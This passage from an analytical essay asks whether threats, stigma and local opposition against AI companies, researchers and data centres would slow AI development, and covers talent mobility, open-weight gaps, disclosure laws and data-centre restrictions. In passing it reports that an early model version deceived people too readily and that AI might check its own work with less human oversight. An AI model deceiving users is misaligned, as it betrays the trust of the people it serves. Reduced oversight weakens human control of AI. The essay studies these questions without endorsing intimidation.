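The attacks do not seem to have discredited the whole movement, which was the strongest fear of the campaigners' friends. Over a thousand employees were willing to support slower development, and chief executives adopted some of the campaigners' language. But lawful pressure might have grown even faster without the attacks.

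### The employees who could slow the work

Threats against AI companies also affect employees who share some of the attackers' fears. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to remove their badges when leaving the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. Those precautions applied to staff testing whether a new model was safe to release as well as to those racing to finish it.

Some people argue that threats could make AI more dangerous by driving away the staff most able to slow it down. A safety researcher can report a failed test, argue for a delay or warn the public about something outsiders can't see. These researchers may already have doubts about their employer, so a threat could be enough to make them leave. Those who stay may find it harder to object, because colleagues under attack could mistake criticism for disloyalty.

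Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 200 of them unusually cautious. Threats lead 20 of the cautious researchers (10 per cent) and 40 of the others (5 per cent) to resign. The company replaces all 60, but only six of the recruits are cautious, so the number of cautious researchers falls from 200 to 186. The offset is 1, because the company does as much work as before, though slightly less cautiously. The change would matter more if the 20 cautious researchers who left included the few people with authority to delay a release.

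One objection is that cautious employees have rarely used such power, at least in public. The July letter asked governments to act but did not announce that its signatories would stop working. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September gave up any influence inside the company to criticise it from outside. Anthropic also dropped its commitments to pause while presenting itself as the responsible alternative to OpenAI. If cautious employees mostly help their companies build better products, losing them might even slow AI down.

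The public record probably understates the influence of cautious staff, because a company has little reason to announce that its employees persuaded it not to run a risky experiment. The July letter also gives the argument some support. A statement by 1,100 people who build AI is harder to dismiss than one by 1,100 protesters, and the signatories could sign as AI company employees only because they had stayed. But the letter doesn't show that any of them delayed a model, and there is still no evidence that threats have made cautious staff more likely than their colleagues to resign.

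Lawful stigma has the same problem, perhaps a worse one. A threat to a building can frighten employees whatever they think about AI, but shame works best on those who already worry that their work is wrong. The same kind of sorting occurred in the Swiss laboratory markets.

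## Where AI work could go if researchers were targeted

A researcher who leaves an AI company slows the technology only if nobody else soon does the same work. There is no evidence yet that threats have made a frontier developer lose a project, so we can't measure how much of the lost work others would take up. But we can use the five questions from the first section to judge whether AI is more like Huntingdon's safety tests, which several laboratories could run, or Ringach's experiments, which depended heavily on one person.

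### Rivals close behind

The newsletter Interconnects AI counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. More companies make open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on one widely used index were closed and the next four were open.

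*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) checks when a publicly available closed model first matched the scores of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group, makes similar comparisons with an index that combines many tests and finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests, eight of them private.

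| Who is behind the best closed or American models | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, from China, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models on public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
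| Open-weight models on private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |

The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they hadn't released, which would make the true gap wider.

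The size of the gap matters a great deal if Yudkowsky is right that one success anywhere would endanger everyone. If every company with a leading closed model stopped work and the others continued at their present pace, someone else would reach the leaders' current level in roughly three to ten months. Even a complete halt by the leaders might therefore delay progress by less than a year. Frightening the staff of one leader would delay it much less, because the other leaders would continue.

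However, companies that follow the leading developers might slow down without them. Some train their models on the answers of stronger ones, a method called distillation, and would no longer have stronger models to train on. They also have far less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Catching up with an existing model is probably easier for such companies than building the next one.

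### Research by AI systems

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies and do a growing share of their research. That share is hard to express as a single percentage because writing code, choosing experiments and judging results are different jobs. This automation changes what a company loses when people leave.

Suppose AI does 60 per cent of a company's research and threats drive away a tenth of its researchers. If the AI's work doesn't depend on theirs, output falls by 4 per cent. If a person still has to choose every experiment and check every result, output could fall by 10 per cent. In that case, losing the people who direct the AI systems and decide whether to trust their results would hurt most.

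A company short of researchers might let the AI check more of its own work. The research would then continue at nearly the same speed but with less human supervision, which could make it more dangerous.

### People move more easily than computers

Logothetis needed scanners, animals and engineers in Shanghai before he could resume his research. An AI researcher mostly needs access to computers, which may already be in another state. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in several countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A frightened employee in San Francisco could transfer abroad and keep the same project. The move would appear as emigration in national statistics, but the company would lose almost nothing.

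Many leading researchers have already moved countries. MacroPolo, an American think tank, found in its *Global AI Talent Tracker* that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Threats could make returning home more attractive to some of the researchers from China. But China also recruits scientists with money and laboratories, so a rise in returns after April 2026 wouldn't show that they left out of fear.

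Computing power moves much more slowly. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A shortage of computing power can limit how many customers a developer serves. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computers, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

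A researcher who joined a company like that might not have the computing power to test their ideas. The offset would therefore be close to 1 if researchers moved between the richest developers, and lower if they went to a university or a small firm.

### Customers and governments

If threats closed an AI developer, much of its revenue would probably go to competitors, who could use it to hire the developer's staff. Customers have close substitutes. Mozilla found an open-weight model that scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 30 per cent of the price. The rush for Kimi K3 also suggests that demand is strong, even though nobody has to buy AI models, unlike the tests that Huntingdon sold, which regulators required.

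Demand is weaker for research that doesn't improve a product. If a scientist abandons a study of how models deceive their users, there may be no customer waiting for another laboratory to finish it. Threats that drove away equal numbers of safety researchers and product engineers could therefore reduce safety research more than product development.

Governments have strong reasons to keep AI developers operating. American officials want to keep the country's lead over China and the investment that developers bring. British ministers faced similar pressure in 2004, when drug companies threatened to move their research abroad, and responded with new police units and a new law.

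If AI companies suffered a similar series of attacks, a minister could extend that law, the *Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005*, to them fairly quickly. No American official has an equivalent power, but Congress could pass a law modelled on the animal enterprise terrorism statute. Either step would make a campaign like SHAC's harder to run. A broader law might also cover peaceful critics, and animal charities fear that Britain's new offence of interfering with the life sciences already does.

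Governments could make targeted researchers harder to replace. A US ban on publishing model weights, for example, would stop American companies from giving their work to anyone who wanted to continue it. According to Mozilla, the US government debated such a ban in 2026 and decided against it.

### What outsiders would stop seeing

Much of what critics and regulators know about frontier developers comes from the companies themselves. Some of it appears in system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe each model's abilities, faults and testing. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester, Apollo Research, had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic also explained how it had changed the model before release.

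Knowing who works at a lab also helps outsiders judge accusations from its staff. When Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". People took the accusation seriously because they knew what his job had been. If OpenAI had hidden its researchers' names and roles, he could still have spoken, but outsiders would have struggled to tell whether he was in a position to know.

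State laws are making some disclosure mandatory for AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), an Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028.

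| Source | What outsiders learn | What they could lose | Protection in state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Methods and failures that other scientists can check | Most of it | None |
| System cards | Test results for a released model | Anything beyond the legal minimum | California requires a shorter report with each new model |
| Outside testing | Whether a company's own results hold up | Voluntary tests | Illinois audits from 2028 |
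| Named staff | Who does the work, and who has left | Nearly all of it | None, though whistleblowers have some protection |

The laws leave companies room to disclose less. California lets developers remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, and a company whose staff had received threats could plausibly argue for removing more. Auditors may also learn things that are never made public.

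A company could hide its researchers' names and still publish their work by putting a team's name on the paper and giving the list of authors to a regulator. That would protect junior staff from harassment by strangers while letting other scientists check the work. But journalists and campaigners would no longer be able to tell if, say, half of a safety team had resigned.

### A few scientists and a few suppliers

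The best argument that targeting would work is that only a handful of people may have the experience to run the largest training projects. Companies behave as if these people were very hard to replace. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. A Meta executive accused him of exaggerating, but nobody disputes that the offers were enormous. If twenty such people gave up AI, their employers couldn't replace them through ordinary hiring.

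The industry also depends on very few suppliers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of those chips. SHAC failed because Huntingdon could always find another lender, bank or insurer, but an AI company that lost its source of chips might not find a replacement for years.

Both points are true, but neither shows that intimidation would succeed. A company that will pay $100 million for a scientist can also pay for guards, a move abroad or a long period of remote work. Scientists who leave under pressure may take their knowledge to a rival. Huntingdon's brokers gave in because its business was worth little to them, whereas chip makers earn much of their income from AI. Governments also regard their chip makers as vital, so they would probably respond sooner to an attack on them than to one on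 a software company.

Miller's argument for stigma avoids some of these problems. Guards can't protect researchers from their friends' disapproval, and a scientist who comes to think the work is wrong has less reason to resume it at a rival. Stigma could also discourage students before they acquire rare skills. But it would take years to shrink the workforce this way, and by then AI systems may do much of the work those students would have done.

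### Whether disapproval changes who works in AI

The clearest case of disapproval changing an AI company's business is Google's contract for Project Maven, which was to help the American military analyse drone footage. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against it and about a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew it. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, so the protest changed who did the work without ending it. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

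Very few of the people who objected to Maven left. The letter probably worked because managers feared wider trouble among staff who were hard to replace, which suggests employees can have more influence by threatening to leave than by leaving.

Resignations over safety are easier to find than evidence that they slowed AI work. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of resigning and continued similar research there. The Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026 also objected publicly to the race, but we can't tell from two cases how many others left quietly or never applied. Companies could answer that question by publishing how many candidates decline offers and why, but they have little reason to, and a rising refusal rate might reflect better offers elsewhere.

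People who worry about AI disagree over whether to discourage others from taking jobs at AI companies. In 2024 Raymond Arnold argued that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, should remove OpenAI from its job board. He thought the company's conduct had made it a poor place to send idealistic people. 80,000 Hours kept listing some safety and security jobs there because it thought the work could still be valuable.

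Part of the disagreement is about who would take the job instead. Suppose an applicant would add ten units of progress a year and the next candidate would add eight. If the applicant refuses the job, the company slows by only two units a year, and the job may go to someone less careful. This favours taking a safety job if the company would otherwise fill it badly. It is a weaker argument for taking a job that makes models more powerful, because someone worried about that progress should prefer a less able replacement.

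Arnold's side can reply that considering only one person's refusal leaves out the effect of a shared norm. A company can replace one person who refuses with the next candidate, but if hundreds refuse, the next candidate may be much worse or much more expensive. The premium that tobacco companies pay their executives suggests that rich employers would pay more to fill stigmatized jobs, but it doesn't show that they could hire for a skill that only a few dozen people have. Stigma might therefore work best on researchers with the rarest skills, if they care what other people think.

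A norm can also distinguish between jobs, as 80,000 Hours tried to do. Shaming everyone at a company treats the person who tests a dangerous model the same as the person who rushes its release. But the distinction is hard to maintain, because safety research can also make a product more useful and its maker more respectable.

### Data centres and lawful opposition

Opponents of data centres have stopped far more than people who threatened AI companies have. A data centre needs a particular piece of land, a connection to the electricity grid and usually a permit from local officials, so residents can oppose one by attending a hearing, suing or voting, without threatening anyone. Many object to noise, water use and electricity bills rather than to AI itself.

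| Period in 2026 | Projects | Announced value | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 75 | About $130 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| April to June | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed |
| July to September | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled only |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and the second from the group's later figures, reported in TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The two rows total 120 projects, though a project delayed in both quarters may be counted twice. The third row is Relae's count, reported in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026). Relae uses a narrower definition, so the drop from 45 to 16 doesn't mean that opposition weakened. Its 16 cancellations are more than double the seven it counted in the same quarter of 2025. Local governments refused seven of the 16 projects and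 stopped four with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

The largest recent defeat was the Digital Gateway in Virginia, a plan for 22 million square feet of data centres beside a Civil War battlefield. A court cancelled the county's rezoning decisions in a case over whether officials had given proper public notice, and the developer QTS abandoned the project in July 2026, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026).

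By October 2026, local governments in 445 American counties had adopted 603 restrictions on data centres, nearly nine-tenths of them that year. Miklian (2026), in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*, matched these restrictions to 2,191 projects. More than half of the counties had no recorded project when they acted. In November, the restrictive side won all 42 ballot questions about data centres, each with at least 60 per cent of the vote. Most of these places had voted Republican in 2024.

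It is less certain that the restrictions stop construction. Builders had started 16 per cent of projects in counties that acted within six months of an announcement, compared with 47 per cent of other projects. But most projects in the first group were announced in 2026, so builders had little time to start them. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for size, the gap shrank to 7.9 percentage points, and the data were also consistent with no effect.

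Timing also makes it hard to tell whether the restrictions caused the cancellations. Of the 24 cancelled projects in counties that acted early, ten had a recorded cancellation date before the restriction. Some restrictions also exempt the project that prompted them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications but let two existing projects continue under the old rules.

### Whether the data centres moved

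Some data centre projects moved only a short distance. In Spanish Fork, Utah, a company called Volition chose another building in the same city after residents complained, according to KSL's *Volition moves proposed Spanish Fork data center location after resident concerns*. Amazon dropped four planned data centres in Northern Virginia, where the land will go to housing and other uses (Tom's Hardware's *Amazon bows to local backlash over AI data centers*). These cancellations don't show whether Amazon built the same capacity in another state.

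Nobody has published an offset for these projects. Miklian says that telling abandoned projects from relocated ones will take longer follow-up. The offset probably depends on what limits construction. Axios reported in February that up to half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could face delays, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. If transformers are scarce, a cancelled project frees some for another site, and the offset may be close to 1. If suitable land with a permit is scarce, more of the capacity disappears.

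The national effect looks small so far. The 25 data centre projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of power, while analysts expect American data centres to need 106 gigawatts by 2035 (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). Even if none of the cancelled capacity moved elsewhere, the loss would be about 4 per cent of that expected demand.

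When projects move, the burden may fall on poorer people. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026) covers 46 data center projects that opponents had stopped or stalled since 2024. The surrounding communities were close to the American average, with slightly higher incomes, and almost none had many poor or non-white residents. A developer looking for a new site may well choose a place less able to resist.

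Developers gain little by threatening to build a data centre elsewhere if residents want them to do so. In Britain, by contrast, drug companies won protection by threatening to leave. National governments want AI investment, but a county that expects few jobs from a data centre may be glad to lose it. States can override counties, either to allow data centres or to ban them. Data Center Watch reports that Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban, which would have left developers free to build in other states but not in other Maine counties.

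This opposition also tends to make information public, because officials have to hold hearings and publish applications. Gutierrez found that the most consistent complaint was secrecy about a project, so companies that respond to threats by hiding their work might add to the public distrust they face elsewhere.

### The break-even point for AI

Under the rule from the first section, total danger falls only if the moved work becomes less than 1 ÷ *d* times as dangerous, where *d* is the offset. Suppose frontier AI research carries 100 units of danger and threats stop work carrying ten of them. The numbers in this example are invented, because nobody has measured an offset for AI.

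| Offset | Situation it might describe | Work that ends, in units | Break-even *r* | Total danger if moved work becomes 1.5 times as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Rare experts leave AI and few can continue their projects | 7 | 3.33 | 94.5 |
| 0.6 | Rivals take over some projects and drop others | 4 | 1.67 | 99 |
| 0.9 | Most staff join rivals with plenty of computing power | 1 | 1.11 | 103.5 |

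The highest offset seems most realistic for ordinary engineers at a large company, who have several similar employers to choose from. The lowest might fit a few senior scientists, if they left the field altogether. Even then, an offset of 0.3 soon after they left could rise as others learned to do their jobs.

Moved work could be more dangerous if it went to an open-weight developer, since anyone can alter a published model and nobody can recall it. But open weights also let independent scientists examine a model directly, so *r* isn't always above 1 in that case. Work could be less dangerous if it moved to a company that tests its models more carefully.

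In the table, the danger of the work that does not move is fixed at 90 units. Suppose instead that threats make this work more dangerous by leading the remaining companies to cancel outside tests and publish less, while the moved work is no more dangerous than before. The danger of the remaining work would then have to rise by 7.8 per cent to cancel the benefit at an offset of 0.3, by 4.4 per cent at 0.6, and by 1.1 per cent at 0.9.
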